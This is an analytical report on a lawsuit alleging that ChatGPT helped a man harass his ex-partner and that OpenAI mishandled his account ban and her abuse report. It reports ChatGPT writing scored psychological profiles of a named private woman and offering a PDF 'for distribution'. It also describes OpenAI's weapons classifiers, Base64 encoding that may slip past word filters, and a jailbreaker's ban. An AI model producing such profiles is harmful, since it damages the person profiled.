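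The complaint alleges that the reports rested entirely on the user's one-sided inputs, but ChatGPT may also have had some of Doe's own words. The appendices to "Reputation, Remittance, and Rupture" list an email exchange from April 2025 and a transcript of "Recording 683". If he uploaded these, he still chose which of her words ChatGPT received. He attached another audio file, numbered 1387, to an email to OpenAI, so he may have had hundreds of recordings to choose from. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot misled its listener by selecting which true facts to present. Here the user could have done the selecting himself before ChatGPT wrote the reports.

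Language models can infer something about personality when they have better information. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) tested how well they reason about people's psychological traits from limited data, using anonymised records from 816 volunteers. The models captured how traits go together but exaggerated it, producing profiles that were more consistent than those of real people. The researchers think the models were filtering out random noise in what the volunteers had reported about themselves, which is reasonable with a person's own answers. If ChatGPT did the same with an angry ex-partner's account, it could have turned a few accusations into a thoroughly bad character, and all twelve scores may simply reflect which person it favoured. The study didn't test this, but it would explain why the user scored near-perfectly on several dimensions while Doe scored badly.

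The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists to give opinions on a person's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination. When an examination isn't practical, as sometimes happens in court cases, a psychologist may still give an opinion but must explain how the missing information weakens it and must limit the conclusions accordingly. Neither of the public reports contains such a warning.

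In "Pathology by Projection", ChatGPT condemned Doe for diagnosing the user, writing that diagnostic labels require "informed consent, professional licensure, direct subject examination" and a thorough analysis of the evidence. Two paragraphs later, it attributed her behaviour to trauma, though it had neither examined her nor obtained her consent. These reports are also the basis of her claim that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence.

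### What ChatGPT added to the harassment

Edelson PC argues that the volume, speed and apparent authority of ChatGPT's documents made this harassment different in kind from the letters and emails people sent to harass former partners long before chatbots existed.

The argument about speed is convincing. In an email to OpenAI shortly after it restored his account, the user listed about 110 files and claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers: "I'm writing them so fast I don't even have time to read." The list shows how much he could produce with ChatGPT's help, though not how many reports he made about Doe, since most of the files concern breathing, smoking or language. He needed only to use the same method to write about her.

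He may not have read the reports about Doe closely either, since "Reputation, Remittance, and Rupture" still ends with ChatGPT offering him summary briefs or "a PDF version for distribution". That line makes it hard to argue that he wrote the text himself and used ChatGPT only for spelling. It also means that ChatGPT offered to prepare a hostile profile of a private person for circulation, though he may have mentioned distribution first.

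It is harder to judge how authoritative the reports seemed to the people who received them. A manager who receives a scored report on an employee's honesty may wonder about it even if the prose is strange, though much of this prose is very strange. One passage diagnoses "maternal consumption strain", and another treats a family death as a symbol of Doe's own state of mind. Both public copies carry a ChatGPT banner warning of "user-generated content that may be unverified or unsafe". Anyone who opened a shared ChatGPT link would probably have seen the banner, but a pasted copy or a PDF could have left it out. The filings don't show which version most people received.

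Doe could have suffered even if nobody believed the reports. The one on her reputation discusses her family and finances, and some of those details may be true. Readers who dismissed the analysis would still have learned things she had told a partner in private. ChatGPT organised those details and attached them to an accusation.

The user himself chose the recipients and sent the documents, and he allegedly faked emails from Doe's company address and left the voicemails. A jury could reasonably find that ChatGPT made the campaign larger and crueller, but it would be much harder to find that the campaign wouldn't have happened without it.

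OpenAI may still be liable for defamation even though Doe's ex-partner sent the reports himself. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a false and damaging statement can be defamatory even if only one person receives it, and that whoever first made it may also be liable when someone foreseeably passes it on. ChatGPT's offer of a PDF would be useful evidence that it was foreseeable he would share the reports. An allegation that Doe lied in answer to a particular question might qualify as a statement of fact, but a score for "integrity" is harder to prove false. Doe's complaint doesn't include a defamation claim, which is surprising given how much of it concerns these reports.

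### The message in Base64

On 31 December 2025 the user left Doe a voicemail warning that she was running out of time to walk away "with your legs intact". Later that day he sent her and members of her family a block of apparently random characters and told them to paste it into any AI and ask for the hidden text. The decoded message, with her name removed, read "has since disappeared and I have no evidence she was alive today."

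He had used Base64, a standard way of rewriting data in 64 ordinary characters. It splits the ones and zeros that represent the text into groups of six and replaces each group with a character from a fixed public table. "Doe", for example, becomes "RG9l". Programmers use it to move files through systems that accept only text. It has no password, so anyone who recognises the format can reverse it in seconds.

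The complaint alleges that Doe's ex-partner used ChatGPT to encode the threat. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) repeats this and cites paragraph 15 of her declaration. In that paragraph, Doe swears only that he sent an encoded threat and told the family to decode it with AI. She would have had no direct way of knowing whether ChatGPT encoded it. That is a plausible guess given how he worked, and the chat logs could confirm it.

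Even if ChatGPT did the encoding, its help probably mattered little. Free websites and a single command on most computers do the same conversion, and a man with his technical background would have had no trouble finding one. The encoding may have made the message more frightening, since the family had to work to uncover it, and may have helped it get past a filter that looks for threatening words, but he could have achieved both effects without OpenAI.

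The complaint faults OpenAI because no safeguard stopped him. A safeguard that checked only the sentence would have had little reason to block it, because a worried friend might write the same words to the police about a missing person. It reads as a threat to someone who knows about the voicemails and the months of harassment before them. ChatGPT could have had some of this context from his earlier chats, and OpenAI had Doe's report from November. It would help her case more that he could still use ChatGPT on 31 December, almost seven weeks after she had asked the company to ban him.

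### What OpenAI's rules prohibited

The user was almost certainly breaking OpenAI's rules. The company's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". They also prohibit profiling people or distributing their private or sensitive information without their authorisation. The policies also ban evaluating or classifying people based on their "social behavior" or "personal traits", and give social scoring as an example.

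Edelson PC quotes these rules and alleges that they applied "at all relevant times". The wording it quotes took effect on 29 October 2025, almost three months after the user told Doe he had sent her the evaluations. Older rules already covered the harassment. According to a copy on the website WiredWhite, they prohibited users from compromising other people's privacy or harming others, including by sharing ChatGPT's output to harass or defame them. For the summer's psychological reports, Doe's lawyers would need to show that the January 2025 version also prohibited profiling. The timing matters less for Doe's own report to OpenAI, because the quoted rules had been in force for two weeks when she sent it.

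"Social scoring" usually refers to a government or company ranking people and treating them differently as a result. A man grading his ex-girlfriend is an unusual case, but OpenAI's wording is broad enough to include it. Read literally, it would also include a user who asks whether his boss is a narcissist. OpenAI can hardly ban everyone who asks such questions, so the rule is of little use for deciding which accounts to close. The harassment rule fits this case better, because the user sent the reports to Doe's colleagues and family after the relationship had ended.

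These policies govern customers and don't by themselves make the model refuse. According to the complaint, ChatGPT helped write material that its user had no right to distribute. Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have trained the model to decline to characterise real, named people.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) left the harassment and profiling rules unchanged when it took effect on 20 November 2026, more than seven months after Doe sued. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions children, high-stakes uses, national security and the training of rival models. The full text also adds a ban on stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. That might cover a report that presented ChatGPT as a licensed psychologist, but the description "Analytical AI Framework", at $3,000 an hour, includes no claim to a licence.

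### Would a current model refuse?

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this request on current models. General results on sycophancy are a poor substitute, because a model that has learned to correct false medical claims may still score a user's ex-girlfriend when asked.

A fair test would give several models the same hostile account of a fictional private person and ask each for a scored psychological report. It would need to include long conversations as well as single questions, because the user had spent months building up instructions, files and his own vocabulary. The researchers would also have to check what the models wrote when they didn't refuse, because a harasser could delete the disclaimer from a full report and use the rest.

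They should also test for the opposite mistake, refusing to discuss real people at all. Someone with a violent partner may describe his behaviour to a chatbot and ask whether it is abuse, and a refusal would leave her without help. Doe's own prompt is also a hard case, because she wanted the user to submit his email and learn that he needed help, but ChatGPT can't easily tell whether the person pasting in an email wrote it. In both cases, a model could reasonably discuss the behaviour but decline to produce a diagnosis, a score or a document to send to someone's employer.

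## The "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag and the restored account

While the user was producing his papers on breathing and his reports on Doe, OpenAI closed his account on suspicion of activity involving mass casualty weapons. It reopened the account the next day. Doe's lawyers say OpenAI knowingly gave ChatGPT back to a dangerous man. The emails prove that OpenAI reversed its decision, but the lawyers mostly infer how and why, and part of their explanation conflicts with their own dates.

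### Four emails in two days

Edelson PC quotes four messages that OpenAI sent the user.

Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him that it had found "ongoing activity" on his account that broke its policies on "Mass Casualty Weapons". It closed the account immediately, without telling him which conversations had caused the problem. He appealed at once. OpenAI acknowledged the appeal and warned that a high volume of requests might delay its answer, but it replied that day. It wrote that "after carefully reviewing your account" it was upholding the ban and would consider no further appeals.

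On 29 August OpenAI told him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access and had restored it. It apologised for any inconvenience but gave no reason. The complaint quotes no second appeal from him, so it is unclear why OpenAI returned to a case it had called closed the day before.

Some of this wording is standard text. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the résumés of cybersecurity candidates. OpenAI rejected that appeal with the same sentence about considering no additional requests. The recruiter concluded that no human had read the appeal, but a company can send a form letter after a real review. Still, the word "carefully" in OpenAI's email to the user isn't evidence of a careful review.

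The apology was also a form letter. According to Coinlive's *OpenAI Banned Then Unbanned AI Hacker Pliny*, OpenAI banned Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets AI models to ignore their safety rules), on 1 April 2025, citing violent activity and weapons creation. It restored the account the same day with almost the same two sentences that the user received in August.

Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI withdrew the ban but not the finding behind it. The apology to Pliny gives their reading more support than the email alone does. "Incorrectly deactivated" naturally means that the finding was wrong too, but OpenAI sent the same apology to Pliny, who deliberately gets ChatGPT to produce forbidden material. OpenAI evidently uses those words for accounts that may well contain alarming content.

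### How OpenAI enforces its rules

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full description of the enforcement process it used in August 2025. The closest is *ChatGPT agent*, a July 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model or product). It covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks, and its safeguards section deals mainly with biological weapons.

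For that product, OpenAI ran a fast classifier on every conversation to determine whether the text was about biology. If it was, a slower reasoning model compared the text with a list of categories, from general scientific explanation up to help with building a weapon, and blocked anything too dangerous. OpenAI also scanned conversations for users trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human experts decided whom to ban, and in extreme cases OpenAI might notify the police.

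OpenAI tested the two checks and published the results. The first classifier flagged 96 per cent of real violations, and 74 per cent of its flags were correct. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model flagged 84 per cent of real violations, and 65 per cent of its flags were correct. OpenAI accepted the reasoning model's false flags because it preferred blocking some harmless conversations to missing dangerous ones.

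Errors were frequent on the difficult examples, which included borderline cases. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these examples were real violations, but if half were, the published figures imply that the reasoning model wrongly flagged about 46 per cent of the others.

OpenAI also tested the banning process on two days of traffic from red teamers, the people it recruits to attack its safeguards. Every active red teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned them all. This is a good result for catching people who seek forbidden material, but the test can't measure how often staff would ban innocent customers, because it included none.

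Later OpenAI documents describe enforcement across its services. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published 19 days after Doe sued, describes trained staff assessing each flagged account or conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can ban the user, escalate the case or dismiss the flag, and a banned user can appeal. Three months later, OpenAI wrote less definitely in *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* that its team "may review flagged content". It is therefore uncertain whether a person reviews every flagged account even now, and neither document establishes what happened in August 2025.

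A ban was a severe response by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes warnings and blocked replies as typical, and bans as limited to a few cases of "egregious behavior". An undated OpenAI help page also lists temporary safety suspensions. A suspension of a few days would have suited this case, because it would have given someone time to review the account before deciding. OpenAI went from a permanent ban to restored access overnight, and the email restoring the account included no warning or conditions.

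OpenAI described its detection tools in a report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, but it does not appear to have published how many accounts it bans over weapons or how many appeals succeed. Without those figures, it is unclear whether this reversal was one of thousands a year and therefore routine, or one of only ten, in which case somebody probably gave the account special attention.

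### Was the category secret?

In a footnote, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI has never publicly disclosed its "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier, and that it appears in none of the company's policies, system cards or safety documents.

The lawyers may be right about the name. It doesn't appear in the safeguards section of the July 2025 system card or on a help page listing OpenAI's reasons for closing accounts, where the nearest entry is "Violence and self-harm". In the usage policies that took effect two months after the ban, OpenAI prohibits developing weapons, including "conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). "Mass Casualty Weapons" could be an internal label for part of that rule. The email to the user also presents it as a policy category and doesn't mention a classifier.

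The footnote is misleading about the practice. Six weeks before the ban, OpenAI had publicly described how it detected and banned people seeking biological weapons. In *GPT-5*, the system card for the model it released that August, OpenAI said it was treating the model's reasoning version as high-risk in biology and chemistry. The ban therefore came soon after OpenAI had strengthened its controls in this area, when errors in a new system would be unsurprising. The emails don't identify the model behind the flagged activity. If it was GPT-5, the flag is not evidence against GPT-4o, the model Doe blames.

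The lawyers also argue that a dedicated flag "strongly suggests" that such content is widespread on ChatGPT, but it doesn't, because a company would want to detect people planning mass murder even if it expected to find very few. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, provides better evidence. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and some had received step-by-step instructions. OpenAI suspended their accounts but reported none of them to the authorities. The number is worrying, but it is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

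### What set off the flag?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what set off the flag, and the user himself may not know.

His work on breathing could easily have confused an automated system. In his list of files, which Edelson PC partly reproduces, one title combines "Aerosol Mechanics" with "Airway Biology", and another is "Controlled Stimulus Exposure and Airway Adaptation". Aerosols and airways are also central to how chemical and biological weapons reach their victims. Other files concern an "Unseen Fetal Hypoxia Catastrophe" (hypoxia is a lack of oxygen) and a claim that 400 million asphyxiations occur in the womb every night. A classifier that detects biology would have been right to flag these files for further analysis. The next step was difficult because the model had to distinguish accusing the medical industry of a mass killing from planning one.

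Forum complaints suggest that such errors happen. In *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, a user reports losing an account over a question taken from a meme, and then losing the appeal. These complaints are weak evidence, because people who did ask for help with a weapon would also call their questions harmless.

On the other reading, OpenAI was right to ban the account and wrong to restore it. Doe's ex-partner believed that powerful people were watching him, and he later sent her threats. He could have asked about explosives or poison, and the phrase "ongoing activity" suggests more than one message, unless it too is standard text. OpenAI had also rejected his appeal before it reversed the ban. If someone read the account carefully on 28 August, that person knew about the breathing papers and upheld the ban anyway.

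The false alarm is the more likely explanation because it fits the evidence without any new assumption. The filings show a large collection of writing about suffocation and quote nothing about building or using a mass-casualty weapon. But Doe's lawyers have only the material her ex-partner chose to send her, and he might have left out his worst conversations.

Even if the flag was wrong about weapons, it could have led OpenAI to something it should have acted on, because the account contained the reports on Doe. Her ex-partner told her on 2 August that he had already sent her psychological evaluations of them both, so some of this material existed before the ban. In its request for the emergency order, Edelson PC argues that OpenAI restored access despite clear signs that he was targeting an identifiable person. This is a better argument than the one about weapons, but it depends on what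 the reviewer opened. Someone checking only whether a paper on aerosols described a weapon could have correctly cleared him without seeing Doe's name.

### The two conversation titles

The complaint's most damaging allegation about the reversal is that a member of OpenAI's safety team reviewed an account containing conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" and decided that banning the user had been a "mistake". The titles come from a screenshot he sent Doe on about 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account on 29 August. The screenshot shows that both conversations existed by the time he sent it, but not whether they existed when OpenAI restored the account.

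ChatGPT normally lists recent conversations first, and a man who used it this heavily would soon have pushed month-old ones far down the list. These two were therefore probably from September, unless he had scrolled down or reopened them. Edelson PC takes the same view later in the complaint, citing the titles as evidence that his delusions were "continuing to escalate after OpenAI restored his account". But the titles can hardly be evidence of what happened after the review if the reviewer could already read them. The firm could argue that he started the conversations before the ban and returned to them in September, but it doesn't allege this.

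The dates don't support the earlier version, which the Daily Journal repeated when it reported that OpenAI allegedly reinstated him "despite finding chat logs" with these titles.

Next to the file on 400 million asphyxiations, the user had typed a comment about mothers choking their babies in the womb that many times a night. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh suggests that ChatGPT helped the user estimate that number in the conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". He calls this "guesswork", but it is a good explanation of the title.

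"Violence list expansion" is harder to explain as harmless. It could mean more people to hurt or more ways of hurting them. But he also considered himself a victim of abuse by Doe, so he may have been adding to a list of violent things he thought others had done. ChatGPT usually generates these titles from the start of a conversation, so he may not have chosen the words. The title would justify opening the conversation, but not assuming what it contains.

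### Who reversed the ban?

The allegation about the safety team member is also a guess. The email of 29 August is signed "The OpenAI team" and mentions no individual. The word "mistake", which the complaint puts in quotation marks, doesn't appear in the emails it reproduces.

A person plausibly reviewed the account, since OpenAI had just told the user that its team was investigating his appeal. But OpenAI might instead have corrected a faulty classifier and restored everyone it had wrongly flagged, or an automated check might have rejected the original result. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a forum post about a ban in June 2026, a student describes a system glitch after which many other users received the "incorrectly deactivated" email. There is no sign of a similar glitch in August 2025, but OpenAI could have sent the user's email without anyone reading his account.

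Even a human reviewer might not have belonged to OpenAI's safety team. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. This too is only an allegation, and it concerns privacy, but it suggests a drawback of the closer review Doe wanted, which is that more people would read private conversations.

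Whether a person or software restored the account affects what OpenAI knew. If somebody read the threats and reports and restored it anyway, that person knowingly accepted the risk. If software restored a batch of accounts, nobody may have known anything about him, and the criticism would be that OpenAI reversed a mass-casualty ban without reviewing it. Doe's lawyers also describe the restoration as negligent entrustment, meaning liability for supplying something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. That claim would be stronger if a person had read the reports and restored the account.

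The chat logs could show when the two conversations began and what they contained, but not necessarily who reversed the ban. That information would be in OpenAI's enforcement records. Doe's lawyers need the classifier's output, any notes from the appeal, and the log entry for the restoration.

### Did the arrest prove the flag right?

Edelson PC argues that the user's January 2026 arrest confirmed that the original ban was "completely necessary", because bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon were "squarely consistent" with the risk OpenAI had identified.

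The arrest is some evidence that he was dangerous. People later arrested over bomb threats are presumably more likely than average to have discussed bombs with a chatbot. But anyone can make a bomb threat without having a bomb or knowing how to build one, and assault with a deadly weapon doesn't require a weapon that could kill many people. The court dismissed the charges in April without a trial. Above all, the arrest came more than four months after the ban, so it can't show what he had typed before the ban.

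The argument that his behaviour in January shows how dangerous he was in August also fits awkwardly with the rest of Doe's case. Her lawyers argue that restoring the account emboldened him and that ChatGPT then made him worse. Both arguments can be partly true, but the more he deteriorated after 29 August, the less his later behaviour shows about the danger he posed at the time.

### Why most alarms are false

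Errors are also to be expected because even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when its target is extremely rare.

Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million users, 800 of whom are dangerous, and a classifier flags 99 per cent of the dangerous users and 0.01 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented, and this classifier is much better than the ones OpenAI tested in July 2025.

- Dangerous users flagged: 800 × 0.99 = 792.
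- Harmless users flagged: 799,999,200 × 0.0001, or about 80,000.
- Share of flagged users who are dangerous: 792 ÷ 80,792, or just under 1 per cent.

About 99 flagged users in every 100 are harmless, although the classifier is wrong about only one harmless user in 10,000. The result depends heavily on that last figure:

| Harmless users wrongly flagged | False flags | Flagged users who are dangerous |
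|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | 50% |

This is also why the 65 per cent precision in OpenAI's test is a poor guide to precision in real conversations. A test set full of real violations gives a system many to flag correctly, but almost all ordinary users are harmless, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a given user is dangerous from one in a million to about one in 100, an almost 10,000-fold increase. That justifies reading the account but not treating the person as a would-be mass murderer. Dangerous users do exist. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge killings without referring her to the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

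### What this means for appeals

If nearly all flagged users are harmless, a fair appeals process will reverse nearly all bans based on flags alone. A next-day reversal is therefore to be expected after a false alarm and does not by itself show carelessness. Human review before a ban should remove many false flags, so the share of banned users who are dangerous should be higher than 1 per cent. How much higher depends on whether anyone reviewed the account before OpenAI closed it.

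The arithmetic still doesn't justify a superficial review. A reviewer who restored every account without reading it would be right 99 per cent of the time but would let all 792 dangerous users back in. OpenAI could afford to spend 20 minutes on each of the 80,792 flagged accounts, which would take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 15 people. The real number of flags could be several times higher, and other kinds of violation need reviewers too, but the cost would still be modest for a company of OpenAI's size.

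Suppose the reviewers correctly judge 95 per cent of harmless users and 95 per cent of dangerous ones. They would restore about 76,000 harmless users and about 40 dangerous ones. Roughly one restored user in 1,900 would therefore be dangerous, which is a small risk but about 500 times the risk from a random user.

For this reason, OpenAI could sensibly keep a reversed flag on file while giving the user full access. The old flag would rarely matter unless something else happened, such as a report from a victim. If dangerous users are 1,000 times as likely as harmless ones to attract such a report, a report raises the chance that a random user is dangerous to about one in 1,000. For a user with a reversed flag, it raises the chance to about one in three, assuming that the flag and the report are independent evidence. That estimate is too high in Doe's case, because the flag concerned weapons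 and her report concerned stalking, and a person can be dangerous in one way but not the other. But the combination would still have been a good reason to review the account again.

Keeping these records would be unfair to some people. In the example, about 76,000 harmless users would have a note about mass-casualty weapons on their accounts, and a malicious ex-partner could make things worse for them with a false report. OpenAI could reduce the harm by showing the note only to reviewers handling a new warning and deleting it after a year or two. It should also record why it reversed the ban. If a reviewer had noted that a classifier misread a recruiter's résumés, the next reviewer would know to ignore the flag. In this case, the reviewer could have noted that the user believed he had uncovered 400 million suffocations a night and wasn't building a weapon.

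According to its content moderation page, OpenAI considers "past or repeat violations" when it decides on a penalty, but a ban it has declared incorrect may not count as a violation. It is not publicly known whether the person who answered Doe's report in November could see that OpenAI had banned the same account in August.

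## Warnings OpenAI received and how it answered them

Before Doe wrote to OpenAI, the user had emailed the company several times. He blind-copied her on these emails, so her lawyers have them. OpenAI could have learned a good deal about him from the emails without opening any of his ChatGPT conversations.

### The user's emails after the ban

When OpenAI restored the ex-partner's account on 29 August, it did not restore his Pro subscription. According to Edelson PC, he wrote to the Trust and Safety team demanding an explanation for the ban and a "monetary credit". He also complained that the company's apology lacked the "rigor" that his "scientific oversight" called for.

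On its own, this email could have come from any angry customer who thought highly of his work. OpenAI had just told the user it had banned him by mistake, and he still couldn't use the premium service he paid for.

His next email, two days later, was more worrying. He complained that more than 48 hours had passed since OpenAI "accused" his account of mass casualty weapons, and he included a link to what he called "AI scientific research". He said the idea for it came from "the greatest relational abuse I have ever been subjected to". The link led to the Behavioral Score Report, which gives Doe's full name and a final score of 26 per cent.

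Edelson PC goes too far in arguing that anyone at OpenAI who read this would have understood at once that he was fixated on her. The quoted part of the email doesn't name Doe and is barely intelligible, and a support worker dealing with a missing subscription had little reason to open the customer's linked research. But anyone who did would have found a hostile, scored profile of a named woman, which was reason enough to pass the email on.

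The Trust and Safety team replied on 31 August as if he had a login problem, telling him to "ensure you are logged into the correct ChatGPT account" and to send a screen recording if that didn't help. He answered in capitals that he needed help very fast and wanted a phone call. He called it "a matter of life or death" because, he said, his work saved lives. The same email discussed the 215 scientific papers. One file he listed is titled "Faked Fear vs. Genuine Fear in Relationships". OpenAI later restored his Pro subscription.

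These emails are better evidence that he was unwell than that he was dangerous. "Life or death" seems to refer to the patients he thought he could save. OpenAI can't diagnose customers from their emails, and many people write to support desks in capitals. Still, forwarding the exchange to whoever had reversed the ban two days earlier would have taken very little effort, and it contained new information about the account.

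### Doe's report

On 13 November the user sent OpenAI an email titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", again blind-copying Doe. He claimed that the medical industry had been corrupting the literature on breathing for more than 100 years, that the evidence was on OpenAI's platform, and that government agencies ignored him. He wrote that OpenAI "should be aware of this at the highest levels".

She forwarded it the same day to the two addresses he had used, for Trust and Safety and general support, with a subject line that began "ChatGPT Enabled Stalking & Harassment". In this email, the Notice of Abuse, she gave his name and account email address and called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She described the scored report he had circulated, the volume of material ChatGPT let him produce, and her anxiety attacks. She warned that the documents were feeding "his severe, reality-distorting beliefs" and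 making him more unpredictable.

Doe asked for a permanent ban. She offered to talk immediately and to send more documents, and she urged OpenAI to consider how this kind of harassment affects women in particular.

Doe had no form to fill in, but she wrote a good report, with an identifiable account, a specific document and a clear request. The passages of her report in the complaint don't mention the August ban, which she knew about from her ex-partner's emails. She couldn't have mentioned the conversation titled "Violence list expansion", because she hadn't yet noticed the titles in his September screenshot.

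The quoted passages also don't mention a threat of violence. Every threat to her life or safety that the complaint quotes came later, so her lawyers overstate her warning when they allege that she told OpenAI he was using ChatGPT to "threaten" her. They don't need that allegation, because OpenAI's rules prohibited harassment even without threats.

### The reply signed "Jomar"

OpenAI replied the next day from its general support address, not from Trust and Safety. The writer, who signed as "Jomar" with no surname or contact details, called the report "extremely serious and troubling", wrote that OpenAI "strictly prohibits" using its services for harassment or stalking, and told Doe that the company was "carefully reviewing the information provided". Doe says she heard nothing more.

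The complaint's introduction also quotes a promise of "appropriate action", but those words don't appear in the passages of the reply that the complaint reproduces later. Edelson PC's request for the emergency order repeats the promise in its introduction but not in its statement of facts. The phrase may come from a part of the email that neither document reproduces. It would help Doe's case, because a person who has been promised action may stop looking for help elsewhere, and "reviewing the information" promises much less.

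Her lawyers also allege that OpenAI "did nothing". Their later wording, that it "took no action she could see", is more accurate, because OpenAI may have reviewed the account and found no violation, or sent the user a warning that Doe never saw. But her lawyers say the account stayed active and unrestricted until they contacted the company in April.

That is hard to defend, because OpenAI probably already had the document Doe was complaining about. The score she quoted matches the 26 per cent in the report the user had linked to at the end of August. Searching OpenAI's inbox for his email address should have found that link. If the link still worked, a reviewer could have confirmed the core of her complaint in a few minutes without searching his private conversations.

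The wait since August may have made this less likely, because a support worker would probably not remember the user's emails after almost eleven weeks and would have had to look them up.

According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI later said that it first learned of the situation on 8 April, 146 days after Doe's report. This could be true if "the situation" meant only the user's release from custody, but it is wrong if the phrase meant his harassment of Doe, assuming that the November reply is genuine, which OpenAI can easily check. The people who prepared the statement had most likely never heard of Doe's report, which would mean that it had gone no further than customer support.

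### What a working process would need

In its April 2026 description of how it enforces its rules, OpenAI mentions no way for an outsider to report a user. This is a serious omission for stalking cases, because the victim knows things that aren't in the user's account. The reports on Doe might have looked like a man brooding over a breakup, but she could tell OpenAI that her ex-partner was sending them to her managers.

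A reporting form for people who don't use ChatGPT could have fields for the account's email address or a shared link, copies of the material, and details of any threats or court orders. It could also include a question about any earlier action against the account that the person knew of, which would have prompted Doe to mention the weapons ban. OpenAI should tell the person reporting what it has decided before it acts, because a stalker who loses his account may guess who reported him. The complaint doesn't allege that the user knew about Doe's email, but he had copied her on his own emails to OpenAI, so she would have been an obvious suspect.

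The report should then prompt OpenAI to pull up everything it already has on the user's account. On 14 November, that was the August ban, its reversal and the user's own emails. None of these proves that he was stalking anyone, but a reviewer trained in harassment cases would know to read them together with what Doe reported.

The reviewer would also need an option between doing nothing and a permanent ban. The user had described a few days without his Pro subscription as a matter of life or death, so a sudden ban might have made him angrier at Doe. OpenAI could have suspended him while it investigated, or stopped ChatGPT from writing about Doe, and given her time to prepare for his reaction. He could have moved to another chatbot, but he would have lost the stored memories and long conversations that supported his beliefs.

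False reports are the hardest part to handle. A violent man could report his ex-girlfriend to get her account closed while she was using ChatGPT to prepare an application for a protective order. A report should therefore lead to a review, never an automatic ban, and the accused person should be able to appeal.

Punishing people who lie would deter some of them, but not this user, who seems to have sincerely believed that Doe had abused him and could have filled in the same form about her. The reviewer would have to look at what each of them had done with ChatGPT and ignore how convinced they sounded. OpenAI had evidence against him in its inbox, and nothing in the filings suggests that Doe used ChatGPT to harass him.

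Acting on a report also raises a privacy concern, since a stranger's accusation could lead OpenAI's staff to read someone's conversations. Staff could limit this by first searching the account only for the name of the person who reported it. In a harassment case, that search would find much of the relevant material. If Doe's complaint is right, it would have found dozens of reports naming her. If the search found nothing, staff could leave the rest of the account unread unless there was other evidence.

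### How other services do it

Social networks and video sites already have a version of this process, partly because the law requires it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to accept electronic reports of illegal material from anyone. The companies must confirm receipt, then tell the person who sent the report what they decided and how to challenge the decision. If someone frequently sends plainly unfounded reports, online platforms must warn them and then stop processing their reports for a time.

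American copyright law has had a similar system since 1998. A copyright owner can ask a website to remove a copy without having an account there. The person who posted the copy can object, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim may have to pay damages. Compared with either system, Jomar's email only confirmed receipt, and no decision followed.

These systems mostly deal with posts that the person complaining can see and link to. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so a victim may know only that someone is suddenly sending her very long documents. Doe was in an unusually good position because her ex-partner had sent her the reports.

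Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, also scans conversations. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, reports that Anthropic's software flagged messages in which a woman allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. Human reviewers judged the messages serious enough to alert the police, who arrested her. She told them she used Claude like a "diary". She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.

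Anthropic's published rule allows it to disclose user data without a court order in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. The Florida case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a report like Doe's, because the threats in that case were in the conversation itself, so nobody outside it needed to point them out.

### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI publicly described its rule for handling threats to others in August 2025, the month it banned and restored the user. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes the company as saying it sent conversations of users "planning to harm others" to a small team of reviewers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* says a reviewer could report someone to the police if that person posed an imminent threat to others. Al-Sibai's headline suggests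 that many people objected because they thought OpenAI was reporting too much.

Doe's email alone probably didn't meet this test, because she described months of harassment but no plan to attack her. OpenAI could have banned the user for harassment without calling anyone, so its failure to contact the police in November is much easier to defend than its failure to suspend him. Whether the law required it to warn Doe is a separate question.

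After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, OpenAI was criticised for reporting too little. On 26 February 2026 O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She said OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 after human review, but had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police.

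O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user might now qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She also made several promises:

- to keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts;
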